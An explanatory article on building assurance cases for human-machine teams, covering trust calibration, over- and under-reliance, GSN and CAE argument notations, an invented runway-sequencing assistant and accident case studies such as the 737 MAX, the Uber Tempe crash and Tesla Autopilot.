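# Assurance cases for human-machine teams: finding trust-related hazards and getting them fixed

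## What an assurance case has to show about trust

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when it argues that the system is safe. The organisation that wants to put the system into service usually writes the case, and a regulator, commander or other authority reads it and decides whether to allow the use. Assurance cases are routine in safety and cybersecurity work, according to *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The standards bodies ISO and IEEE have both adopted them as their preferred way to establish that engineered systems and software are dependable.

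An assurance case for a pressure valve can deal with the equipment alone, but when a person has to act on a machine's output, the case must also cover how people use the machine. Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions: when employed correctly, it dependably does its job well; when employed correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable; and the people who work with it will dependably employ it correctly. The third condition can fail even when the other two appear to hold. Tate's example is software that interprets medical images. In controlled experiments it improved physicians' performance at identifying cancers, but case studies of clinical practice found higher costs and no better detection rates. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. An assurance case based on those experiments might have been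 correct about the software but wrong about the results of using it in clinical practice.

### An invented example: one runway

Suppose an invented airport, for which all figures are illustrative, uses a single runway for landings and departures. A software assistant uses flight plans, radar positions and wind to suggest an order to the tower controller, who accepts, changes or rejects it. The assistant then sends the accepted order to the approach controller, who spaces the arriving aircraft to fit. One morning, an airline replaces a large aircraft with a small one, but the flight plan still lists the old type. The assistant therefore suggests releasing the small aircraft 60 seconds behind a heavy jet, when the rule requires 120 because of the jet's wake turbulence. The controller has accepted forty good suggestions since the shift began and accepts this one too. This is over-reliance, which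 means accepting the machine's output when it is wrong. In the afternoon, the assistant correctly suggests holding a departure because the next arrival is closing unusually fast. The controller, tired of a week of pointless reshuffles, rejects the suggestion and clears the departure, and the arriving crew has to break off its landing. This is under-reliance, which means rejecting, ignoring or switching off the machine when it is right.

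### Claim, argument and evidence

A case for this assistant begins with a claim that the case must show to be true. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, by Adelard, the British firm that developed the notation, defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. The argument is an explanation of how the claim is supported, and the evidence is a reference to something like a test report. Smaller claims support large ones, and evidence supports the smallest.

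The top claim of an assurance case should be specific enough that evidence could count against it. "The assistant is safe" is too vague. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assuring AI that acts in the physical world, says the top claim should identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating domain, who has authority over what, and the criteria for acceptable risk. It places human interaction among the subclaims, along with topics such as cybersecurity and recovery from faults.

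Two diagram notations dominate. CAE is one. The other is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community of practitioners, maintains in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The same small argument for the runway assistant, again with illustrative figures, looks like this in each:

| Content | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
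| Version 1 of the assistant is acceptably safe for qualified controllers to use at this airport | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| Visibility above 5 km, at most 30 movements an hour | Context | Explanatory text inside the claim |
| Argue over the assistant's suggestions, then over the controller's response to them | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| At most 1 suggested order in 1,000 breaks the required spacing | Supporting goal | Subclaim |
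| Controllers reject at least 95% of the orders that break it | Supporting goal | Subclaim |
| Flight plans list the correct aircraft type | Assumption (oval marked A) | Claim marked as an assumption |
| Report on simulated traffic; report on trials with controllers | Solutions (circles) | Evidence |

In GSN, a line with a solid arrowhead runs from each goal to whatever supports it, and a line with a hollow arrowhead attaches context and assumptions. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond under a goal means that the author has left that line of argument undeveloped. Otherwise, GSN differs from CAE mostly in its labels. On its GSN page, Adelard reuses its CAE examples but relabels "argue by considering safety of subsystems" as a strategy. Both notations let an author omit that step when the reasoning seems obvious, which is risky because two readers may fill the gap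 with different reasoning.

SCSC points out that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts, and that using GSN does not make the argument true. A reviewer of the runway case should ask whether the two supporting goals are enough. They aren't if the flight plans are wrong, as they were on the morning of the aircraft swap. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) call such specific reasons for doubt "defeaters" and treat them as part of the case.

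### Why the argument is about a team

The second supporting goal in the table, which concerns the controller, can't be settled separately from the first, because how well controllers catch errors can depend on how often the machine makes them. With the illustrative figures above, 1 order in 1,000 breaks the spacing and 5% of those get past the controller, so a bad order goes through once in 20,000 suggestions. Suppose a new version makes a tenth as many errors, 1 in 10,000. Controllers now hardly ever meet one, so they check less and reject only 40% of the bad orders. Bad orders then go through at a rate of 0.6 in 10,000, or about 1 in 16,700, which makes the runway slightly more dangerous than it was with the older version.

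The percentages are invented, but experiments support the mechanism. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, describes studies in which operators missed the failures of highly reliable automation when they had other tasks to do as well. Operators who only had to monitor the automation caught almost all of its failures. Later experiments with experienced pilots, and with rarer faults, gave the same result.

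A human-machine team consists of people and machines that pursue the same goal, each affect the situation and coordinate their actions. The runway assistant and the controller form such a team. Both work towards a safe and busy runway, an accepted order changes what the approach controller does, and the assistant rearranges the other aircraft when the controller moves one. A wind gauge in the same tower is not part of the team, however much the controller depends on it. A briefing from IDA also distinguishes teaming from simply using a system to accomplish a task. It concludes that evaluators need quantitative, objective and mission-relevant measures of the team, in addition to measures of the human and the machine. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced test frameworks that include one for human-systems integration and one for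 models.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech "trust" can mean a feeling, a decision or a merit of the thing trusted. An assurance case needs the three apart, because each calls for different evidence. For Lee and See trust is an attitude: a person expects that a machine, or another person, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are exposed to the consequences. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), a recent review, still treats this as the widely accepted definition. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting, checking or overriding what the machine puts out. Trustworthiness is the machine's actual fitness to be depended on for a given task and setting. (Tate's third condition folds the operator into that last word. The narrower sense is handier in an assurance case, since it keeps the machine's fitness and the operator's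 conduct in separate claims that can fail separately.)

Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. A controller who trusts the assistant may have no time to consult it, and one who doubts it may accept the order it suggests anyway because six pilots are calling at once. Self-confidence matters as well. In one study of a navigation aid for drivers, errors reduced trust in the aid and use of it more in a city the drivers knew than in one they didn't. So a log of accepted suggestions is evidence about reliance, a trust questionnaire is at best evidence about the attitude, and neither can replace the other.

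Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance on automation *misuse* and its neglect *disuse*. They trace disuse commonly to false alarms, and designers tend to overlook the arithmetic behind these. Suppose 1 order in 1,000 is dangerous, and a warning sounds for 99% of dangerous orders and 2% of safe ones (illustrative figures). In 100,000 orders, it sounds for 99 dangerous orders and 1,998 safe ones, so about one warning in 21 is real. A controller who learns to ignore the warning is right that it is usually false, but will eventually ignore a real one.

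Their fourth term, after use, misuse and disuse, is *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and the operator is left with whatever the machine does not do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an assurance case that attributes every bad acceptance or rejection to operator error could miss causes in design and management.

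### Why the aim is calibrated trust

Raising people's trust in a good machine can reduce under-reliance, but the added trust carries over to the occasions when the machine is wrong. The first item of Lee and See's design advice is therefore "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Trust is not hard to raise. Lee and See report that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures, and that people judge websites partly by features with no obvious link to what the system can do.

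In their account, appropriate trust has several components. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability; it is poor when a large change in capability changes trust only slightly. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. Resolution and specificity matter because an average can hide large differences between situations. Suppose the runway assistant is right 99% of the time in steady wind and 80% of the time just after the runway has changed direction, and a tenth of its suggestions fall in the second period (illustrative figures). Overall it is right about 97% of the time. A controller who always expects 97% is well calibrated on average but badly over-trusts the assistant after every change of direction. For an assurance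 case, calibrated trust has to mean trust that rises and falls with the machine's trustworthiness from one situation to the next.

Low trust can therefore be correct. Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of the machine's capability, so in their sense it is always a mismatch. In the ordinary sense, distrust of a poor system is warranted, and a campaign to overcome it would do harm. If controllers reject half of the assistant's suggestions, the first question is whether half of the suggestions were bad. General suspicion is not a safeguard either. In one experiment that Lee and See review, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected and tentatively suggest that trusting people may adjust their trust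 better.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) accept the usual standard, that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, but argue that researchers apply it far beyond the cases it suits. They say trust can be called calibrated only if someone can judge whether the machine's output was correct, against a fixed reference point, in a decision whose goals and options are already settled. Many medical, legal and financial decisions do not meet these conditions. The argument is conceptual, illustrated by a hiker's choice of path and not tested by experiment, but an assurance case should still respect the limit it sets. A claim about calibrated trust makes sense when the question is whether an order breaks the spacing rule, because that has a correct answer. The claim may not make sense when the question is whether the order is the best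 one and delay, fuel and a sick passenger must be weighed against each other.

### Different readers decide different things

Even where correctness is clear, "trust" can obscure whose trust is at stake. Tate critiques a policy proposal that testing should "build trust" with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who hands it a task. The commander needs assurance, meaning enough justified confidence to authorise the system in specified circumstances. The operator needs a basis for relying on it appropriately from one task to the next, which depends on interface design, training and familiarity as well as test results. Regulators ask whether the system conforms to laws and standards. The public may be reassured by facts that have no value to a regulator. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, for example, it publicised that the captain's wife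 and the first officer's mother were on the first flight.

The runway controller decides on one suggestion at a time and needs to see on the screen when an aircraft's type is unconfirmed. The tower's manager decides whether the assistant runs at all on a foggy day with two trainees on shift, and needs results broken down by conditions. The regulator decides whether the airport may use the assistant, and needs to see the whole argument, including its assumptions. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 (illustrative) might help the manager and the regulator, but the controller can't use it to judge the order now on the display. Tate therefore proposes replacing general talk of trust with a specification of which evidence supports which claim, for which stakeholders, and at what level of confidence.

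### From hazard to retest

Tate also argues that developers cannot build trust into a machine before people work with it, because the right forms of interaction often emerge only through trial and error. But the machine's side of that interaction is built into its hardware and software, and later changes to training or displays generally cannot fix it, so work on trust has to begin during design. The US Defense Department's guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test at that stage, to avoid costly rework.

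A trust-related hazard is a condition in which mismatched trust or reliance can lead to harm. At the invented airport, one such hazard arises when the assistant bases a suggestion on an out-of-date aircraft type and the suggestion looks like all the others. When a review, an analysis, a trial or a day's operation exposes the problem, someone records it as a finding, and someone else must then decide what to do. Remediation is the change that removes or reduces the hazard, together with the check that the change worked. In this case, the assistant might withhold any order that depends on an unconfirmed type. Engineers generally prefer a design change like this to a warning or a reminder in training.

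The retest has to recreate the hazardous conditions, with controllers handling ordinary traffic in which a few flight plans list the wrong aircraft type, and no hint of when to expect them. It also has to cover cases where the assistant's suggestions are good. If the assistant withholds advice too often, controllers have a reason to stop consulting it, and the fix for over-reliance then causes under-reliance. A named authority must then accept or refuse the residual risk. If the retest fails, the finding stays open and the claim that depended on the fix has no support.

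## Starting from accidents: which trust hazards to look for

The out-of-date aircraft type is easy to recognise as a hazard because the story of the invented airport begins with it. A real project has to find its hazards, and a good place to start is the record of what has gone wrong with similar machines. The nuclear industry calls a study of this record an operating experience review. The review looks for safety problems in plants that already run and makes sure that the new design deals with them. In 1997, Higgins and Nasta, in *Human Factors Engineering (HFE) Insights for Advanced Reactors Based Upon Operating Experience*, prepared material for the US regulators who had to judge such reviews of new reactor designs.

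The review belongs at the beginning of design. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had to fit their corrections into existing control rooms, which limited what they could change. Higgins and Nasta liken the information from a review to the results of a full-scale validation test, because the equipment, procedures and crew of an older plant have already worked together. They draw on six kinds of source: the regulator's unresolved safety issues, the lessons of Three Mile Island, letters and notices to operators, studies of operational data, experience with reactors at low power or shut down, and reports of individual events. The entry for an event typically lists the issue, a possible resolution and references. The resolution may change the division of work between people and machines, the displays, the procedures or the training. The review also records features that worked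 well, so that the new design keeps them.

Trust-related hazards need a slightly fuller entry. Designers of automation usually assume something about the operator, so the entry should record that assumption, what the operator saw and did, what evidence could have exposed the assumption beforehand, and what changed afterwards. Few control towers have used anything like the invented runway assistant, so its reviewers would also have to look at accidents in cockpits and cars, where many of the assumptions about people are the same even though the equipment is different.

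### The pilots in Boeing's safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a false sensor reading had set off MCAS.

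*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists four assumptions Boeing made about pilots. They would readily recognise a movement they had not commanded and could counter it with the ordinary controls. Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately "trim", or readjust the stabiliser, to relieve any extra force on the control column. And they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

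Boeing's assumption that pilots would cope helped to justify relying on one sensor. Because of that assumption, Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as "major", a step below "hazardous". According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, this rating spared Boeing two stricter failure analyses. It also allowed a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, when "hazardous" would have required 1 in 10 million. KNKT puts the sensor's actual failure rate at roughly 1 in a million flight hours, a crude estimate from a single accident. That rate meets the limit for "major" but not the one for "hazardous".

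In the Lion Air cockpit, besides triggering MCAS, the false reading made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and brought up alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had assumed, again following FAA guidance, that the crew would respond within three seconds. The captain responded to the first activation in less than two seconds, but he did so by pulling back on the column, and MCAS ran for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. Each use of the switches reset MCAS, which could then push the nose down again five seconds later. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. After the captain handed over control, the first officer's trim inputs were too small to cancel the movements, and the force on the column rose above 100 pounds, exceeding the regulatory limit of 75. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS because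 Boeing had proposed leaving it out and the FAA had accepted.

Boeing had tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but the engineers produced it by moving the stabiliser directly, so the pilots experienced none of the other alerts that a false sensor reading would have caused. KNKT also found that the simulated movement went only to 0.6 degrees, although the final design allowed 2.5 degrees at low speed. It found too that engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would trim each one away. A test that fed in the false reading and simulated all its effects could have exposed this assumption. Boeing also had service records of 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s during or shortly after take-off over 17 years, mostly from failures of this kind of sensor.

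The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they found the solution, which was to switch off the stabiliser's electric trim. A third pilot in the cockpit had warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain's written report left out the shaking control column and the runaway stabiliser, and the airline's duty manager thought the event was an everyday technical problem.

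Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued the first remedy, an instruction that pilots should use the cut-out switches and leave them off. Four months later the Ethiopian crew did move the switches to cut-out, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. The switches appear from the flight data to have been back on about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS then activated once more. Boeing later announced design changes so that MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never command more than pilots could override with the column. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider, for other airliners as well as the 737 MAX, how all the alerts that might accompany a failure would affect pilots.

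When the NTSB published these recommendations, it stressed that they did not analyse the actions of the accident pilots. A hazard review can likewise assess whether the assumption was safe to rely on without deciding whether a better crew would have saved the aircraft.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an other object, and it discarded her previous positions each time. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay in case the alarm was false,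 and to let the human operator take over. Only 0.2 seconds remained after the delay, and the design did not allow emergency braking just to reduce the severity of a crash that it could no longer prevent.

The NTSB found that Uber's strategy assumed an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take control in time. The operator in Tempe spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond. The arrangement could therefore have worked if the operator was watching the road, but it was unlikely to work if she waited for the system to show signs of a problem.

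Uber's own cameras had been recording evidence against the assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. But managers checked the videos infrequently, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. In the autumn of 2017 Uber also cut the crew from two operators to one, on the grounds that a new tablet had simplified the second operator's job of noting unusual events. The change let Uber run more cars, but it gave the remaining operator both jobs and removed the colleague who might have noticed a distracted driver.

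The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a reward for her performance. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of her before the crash. A clean record is weak evidence of attention, since an inattentive operator will also have one until something goes wrong. The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber could have planned for it.

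Before testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put the second operator back and fitted a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Other changes gave protection even if the driver was not paying attention. Uber removed the one-second delay, cut the top testing speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, and reactivated Volvo's own emergency braking, which it had disabled to avoid radar interference. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

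### Owners as supervisors: Tesla Autopilot

Tesla gave ordinary owners a supervisory task similar to the one Uber gave operators it had chosen, trained and filmed. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. For years, Tesla relied mainly on warnings and a sensor that detected force on the steering wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel without looking ahead.

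The NTSB had drawn attention to this in 2017, in its investigation of a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, and recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers find more effective ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened its own investigation in 2021 after a series of Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes. It had enough detail on 109 of the frontal collisions to estimate when the hazard came into view, and in 59 of these an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired weak checks on the driver with a system that worked in a wide range of conditions, and that drivers therefore expected more of the system than it could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to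 play a part.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, while disagreeing with NHTSA's analysis. A software update made alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another (RQ24-009) into whether the update was adequate. Updated cars had crashed, the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The second investigation was still open in 2025, and the agency's file may now contain a later decision.

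### A warning switched off in Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles short of the runway in Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Air traffic control there had a system that compared radar data with a map of the terrain and warned the controller when an aircraft flew too low. The aircraft had a separate ground-proximity warning. The controllers' system had produced so many nuisance alarms that the FAA had set it to ignore everything within 54 nautical miles, which left it active only in a ring one mile wide over the sea.

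This is under-reliance by an organisation. The controller on duty in Guam had no alarm to ignore or act on, because the FAA had inhibited the warning. That decision depended on crews and controllers catching a dangerous descent without it. That night the crew descended too early, and the controller was not following the flight on radar. In its final report, published in 2000, the NTSB named the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach as the probable cause and the FAA's inhibition of the warning as a contributing factor. It calculated that the system, if left on, would have alerted the controller about a minute before impact.

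An inspector could have exposed this assumption by reading the setting, without a simulator. An FAA evaluation noted the setting in 1995, but no correction followed. After the accident, the FAA restored the warning and reviewed the settings of similar systems elsewhere. But the nuisance alarms were a real problem, and ordering people to leave an alarm on does not make it more informative. A lasting remedy has to reduce the false alarms and give somebody the job of checking what has been switched off.

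### The strike on a school in Minab

The most recent case is also the least settled. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI (for example, Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

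The three alleged causes would call for different remedies. Outdated intelligence is a fault in the system's inputs that even a careful operator might not detect. Ignored warnings could indicate a problem in the chain of command. To establish over-reliance, investigators would have to know what the staff saw, how long they had and what they could verify. They can't work this out from the pace of the campaign, because although a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, many teams may have worked in parallel.

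Responsibility is also unclear. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. A hazard review should list Minab as an open case and treat over-reliance as an allegation until an official account appears.

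### What accident reports cannot show

Accident reports are better evidence that something can happen than of how often it does. Investigators know in detail about the Lion Air crew who recovered from the MCAS fault largely because the same aircraft crashed the next day, with the earlier flight still on its recorder. Had it not crashed, the captain's incomplete report might have been the only record. The investigators' reports cover three crews, one of which landed safely, but this doesn't show that pilots recover a third of the time, because nobody looked for the flights on which a similar assumption held and nothing happened.

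Uber's 18 phone violations have the same weakness. The company recorded only the checks that found an infraction, so the violation rate can't be calculated. If managers checked 20 operators, the ban was almost useless, but if they checked 2,000, most operators obeyed it (both totals are illustrative). For the invented airport, an old incident in which a controller accepted a dangerous order would prove that controllers sometimes do, but not whether they reject at least 95% of such orders. Testing that claim takes trials with a known number of dangerous orders and, later, monitoring in service.

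Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. Appicharla (2024), re-examining the Tempe crash in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns that it leads people to exaggerate what others should have foreseen and to confuse the quality of a decision with the quality of its result. A study that relies on an accident report is also limited by what the investigators could obtain. One safeguard against hindsight is to ask what information was available before the accident. Uber had the videos, and the FAA had its inspection report. The argument that Boeing should have foreseen the sensor failure rests on a much weaker warning, 25 events in more than 240 million flight hours.

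Accidents also give a biased sample of hazards. When a controller rejects a good suggestion, the result is usually a delay, which no accident board will investigate. Under-reliance is therefore probably more common than its share of accident reports suggests, and reviewers should look for it in complaints, maintenance logs and lists of disabled alarms.

### Five types of hazard

A single accident can involve several types of hazard, and each needs its own entry because the remedies differ. For the Tempe accident, a camera that keeps the operator's eyes on the road addresses over-reliance, but not a machine that leaves the operator 0.2 seconds to react. The last column applies each type to the invented runway assistant.

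| Hazard type | How it can lead to harm | Where it appeared | What to ask at the invented airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The operator accepts wrong output or stops checking | Tempe; Tesla Autopilot; alleged at Minab | Does a controller catch a bad order after forty good ones? |
| Under-reliance | An operator or organisation ignores, rejects or switches off a machine that is right | Guam | How many pointless reshuffles does it take before controllers stop reading the suggestions? |
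| Too little time to intervene | The operator learns of the problem too late to act | Tempe, where the braking delay left 0.2 seconds | How long before take-off does the controller learn that an aircraft's type is unconfirmed? |
| A wrong picture of what the machine is doing | Displays, manuals or training leave the operator unable to tell what the machine is doing, or why | 737 MAX | Can the controller see which aircraft type the assistant used? |
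| Unclear responsibility | Each party expects another to check, or nobody has the duty to correct a known problem | Guam, where an inspection noted the disabled warning and no correction followed | Who must confirm a change of aircraft: the airline, the tower or the assistant's supplier? |

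## Writing claims about the operator that evidence can refute

The assurance case for the invented runway assistant needs claims that address these hazards. A useful claim names the people, the conditions, the behaviour and a limit. Before anyone collects evidence, its author also writes down which result would show it to be false. "Controllers trust the assistant appropriately" would be a poor claim, because almost any result is compatible with it. If a controller accepts a dangerous order, the author can blame a busy hour and keep the claim.

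It is hard to set a limit on trust itself. Assaad, in *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?*, describes it as a subjective, socially defined human concept that people experience differently. Two controllers with the same score on a trust questionnaire may therefore treat the same suggestion differently. Claims about operators should mostly concern reliance, and a questionnaire can help explain why such a claim failed.

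### Five claims for the runway

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single top claim for AI systems in the US Defense Department: a system used within its defined scope will achieve what its owners intend, at acceptable risk, for as long as it is in service. Nobody can test this claim until the scope, intended outcome and acceptable risk are defined. The runway case already limits its scope to visibility above 5 km and at most 30 movements an hour (both figures are illustrative), and part of the risk is the rate at which dangerous orders get through.

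The table breaks the claim "the team is acceptably safe" into five claims about the machine's performance, the interface, reliance, intervention and monitoring. All its figures are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Within the scope, at most 1 suggested order in 1,000 breaks the required spacing | A replay of 3,000 orders from recorded traffic, in which separate software checks the spacing | 7 or more breaches |
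| The display marks every suggestion that is outside the scope or depends on an unconfirmed aircraft type, and controllers notice at least 95% of the marks before they act | Software tests with planted faults; simulator sessions | One unmarked suggestion, or controllers who notice clearly fewer than 95% of the marks |
| Controllers reject at least 95% of orders that break the spacing and accept at least 90% of those that keep it, both in steady wind and just after a change of runway direction | Simulator trials with 59 planted bad orders in each condition, among many good ones | In either condition, controllers accept 7 or more bad orders, or clearly fewer than 90% of good ones |
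| Controllers learn of a problem at least 30 seconds before the aircraft starts its take-off run, and need at most 15 seconds to withdraw the order | System logs; timed sessions at the busiest hour | A realistic case in which they get less time or need more |
| The airport compares each day's flight plans with the aircraft that flew, and suspends the assistant if more than 1 plan in 500 lists the wrong type | Monitoring records; a drill with planted errors | The check misses a planted error, or the assistant stays on after the limit is passed |

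A test can also leave a claim undecided. If the assistant's true rate is exactly 1 breach in 1,000 orders, a replay of 3,000 orders will show no breaches about 5% of the time and seven or more about 3% of the time. A replay with no breaches therefore gives the claim good support, and seven or more refute it. One to six breaches leave it undecided, and the airport has to replay more traffic. An author who writes down only a pass mark may count a result in that range as a pass.

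In the claim about the display, "unconfirmed" has to mean that nobody has checked the aircraft type with the airline or the crew that day. Software can mark only what it can detect, and on the morning of the aircraft swap the flight plan looked complete. If "unconfirmed" meant only that the entry was blank, the display could pass every test and still fail to warn the controller about the swapped aircraft.

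The claim about reliance needs both of its limits, because a controller could catch every bad order by rejecting everything, or avoid turning down good ones by accepting everything. The 95% limit determines the number of planted orders. Controllers who catch exactly 95% of bad orders would catch 59 in a row only about 5% of the time, so 59 rejections out of 59 give the claim good support. Waiting for 59 real errors isn't practical, because at 1 bad order in 1,000 and one suggestion per movement, it would take nearly 2,000 hours of traffic at the full 30 movements an hour. Testers therefore have to plant the errors, even though controllers who meet errors more often may become more watchful than they are in the tower. Testers should also spread the 59 orders over many controllers, because 59 correct rejections by one person are evidence only about that person.

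The claim about intervention covers the means to intervene as well as the time. A tower controller who changes their mind about an accepted order must be able to withdraw it from the approach controller as well. A timing test that stops when the controller presses "reject" would leave out that withdrawal.

### Justifying the steps between claims

Even if all five claims are true, the top claim follows only if the step from one to the other is sound. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of argument templates for Adelard, use five standard "blocks" for such steps. Each block has a *side claim*, which justifies the step. The runway case needs all five:

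- *Concretion* gives a vague claim a more precise meaning. "Reliance follows the machine's competence" becomes the 95% and 90% limits, and the side claim is that these two numbers capture what matters.
- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. Here it replaces controllers in the tower with controllers in a simulator, and the side claim is that they behave alike in both.
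- *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts. The side claim is that the five claims in the table leave nothing out.
- *Calculation* derives one value from others, such as the earlier rate of 1 bad order in 20,000 suggestions. The side claim is that controllers still miss only 5% of bad orders when errors are that rare.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim to a report, and the side claim is that the report supports it directly.

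Authors often leave side claims out of the diagram to save space, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, but a real case has to state and justify them. In the runway case, the side claim for decomposition is false because none of the five claims limits how often a controller rejects a good suggestion and then chooses a worse order unaided. The safety team could add a sixth claim that the orders controllers devise themselves break the spacing no more often than they did before the assistant was introduced.

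### What the published methods provide

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a University of York method by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), divides the top claim by operating context. It requires one argument that the system is sufficiently safe inside the context its developers defined, and another that it remains so outside. The second argument covers both unplanned excursions and planned periods when a human operator takes control. SACE is for systems that make decisions free from direct human control, so it does not quite cover the runway assistant, which only makes suggestions. But dividing the top claim this way shows that the table is also missing a claim that controllers can still order the traffic safely without the assistant, as they must when fog takes visibility below 5 km. Months of accepting its suggestions may have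 left them out of practice, which sessions with the assistant switched off could test.

Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and they leave out assurance activities after deployment and the additional problems of several autonomous systems working together. Adelard's templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor based on machine learning, and later changes to the system. For claims about operators, the blocks and side claims are more useful than the templates' subjects.

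Kapusta and colleagues' framework divides the work into three phases. In the first, developers define the claims, the evidence they will need and how stakeholders will review the case. They also document foreseeable misuse and the interactions between people and the AI. In the second, they assess the system, choose an improvement for each issue, verify that they have made it, validate that it solves the problem, and submit the case for acceptance. In the third, they maintain the case while the system is in service. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave the methods, limits and division of responsibilities to the organisation that uses the framework, so the airport has to decide for itself whether 95% is the right limit.

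They call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in its top claim and have accepted the case. That confidence belongs to a commander or a regulator, so the claim about operators' reliance still needs its own evidence. Assaad presents a risk-based framework for assuring the people in the team. If people experience trust differently, the airport should look at the controller who catches the fewest bad orders as well as the average over all controllers.

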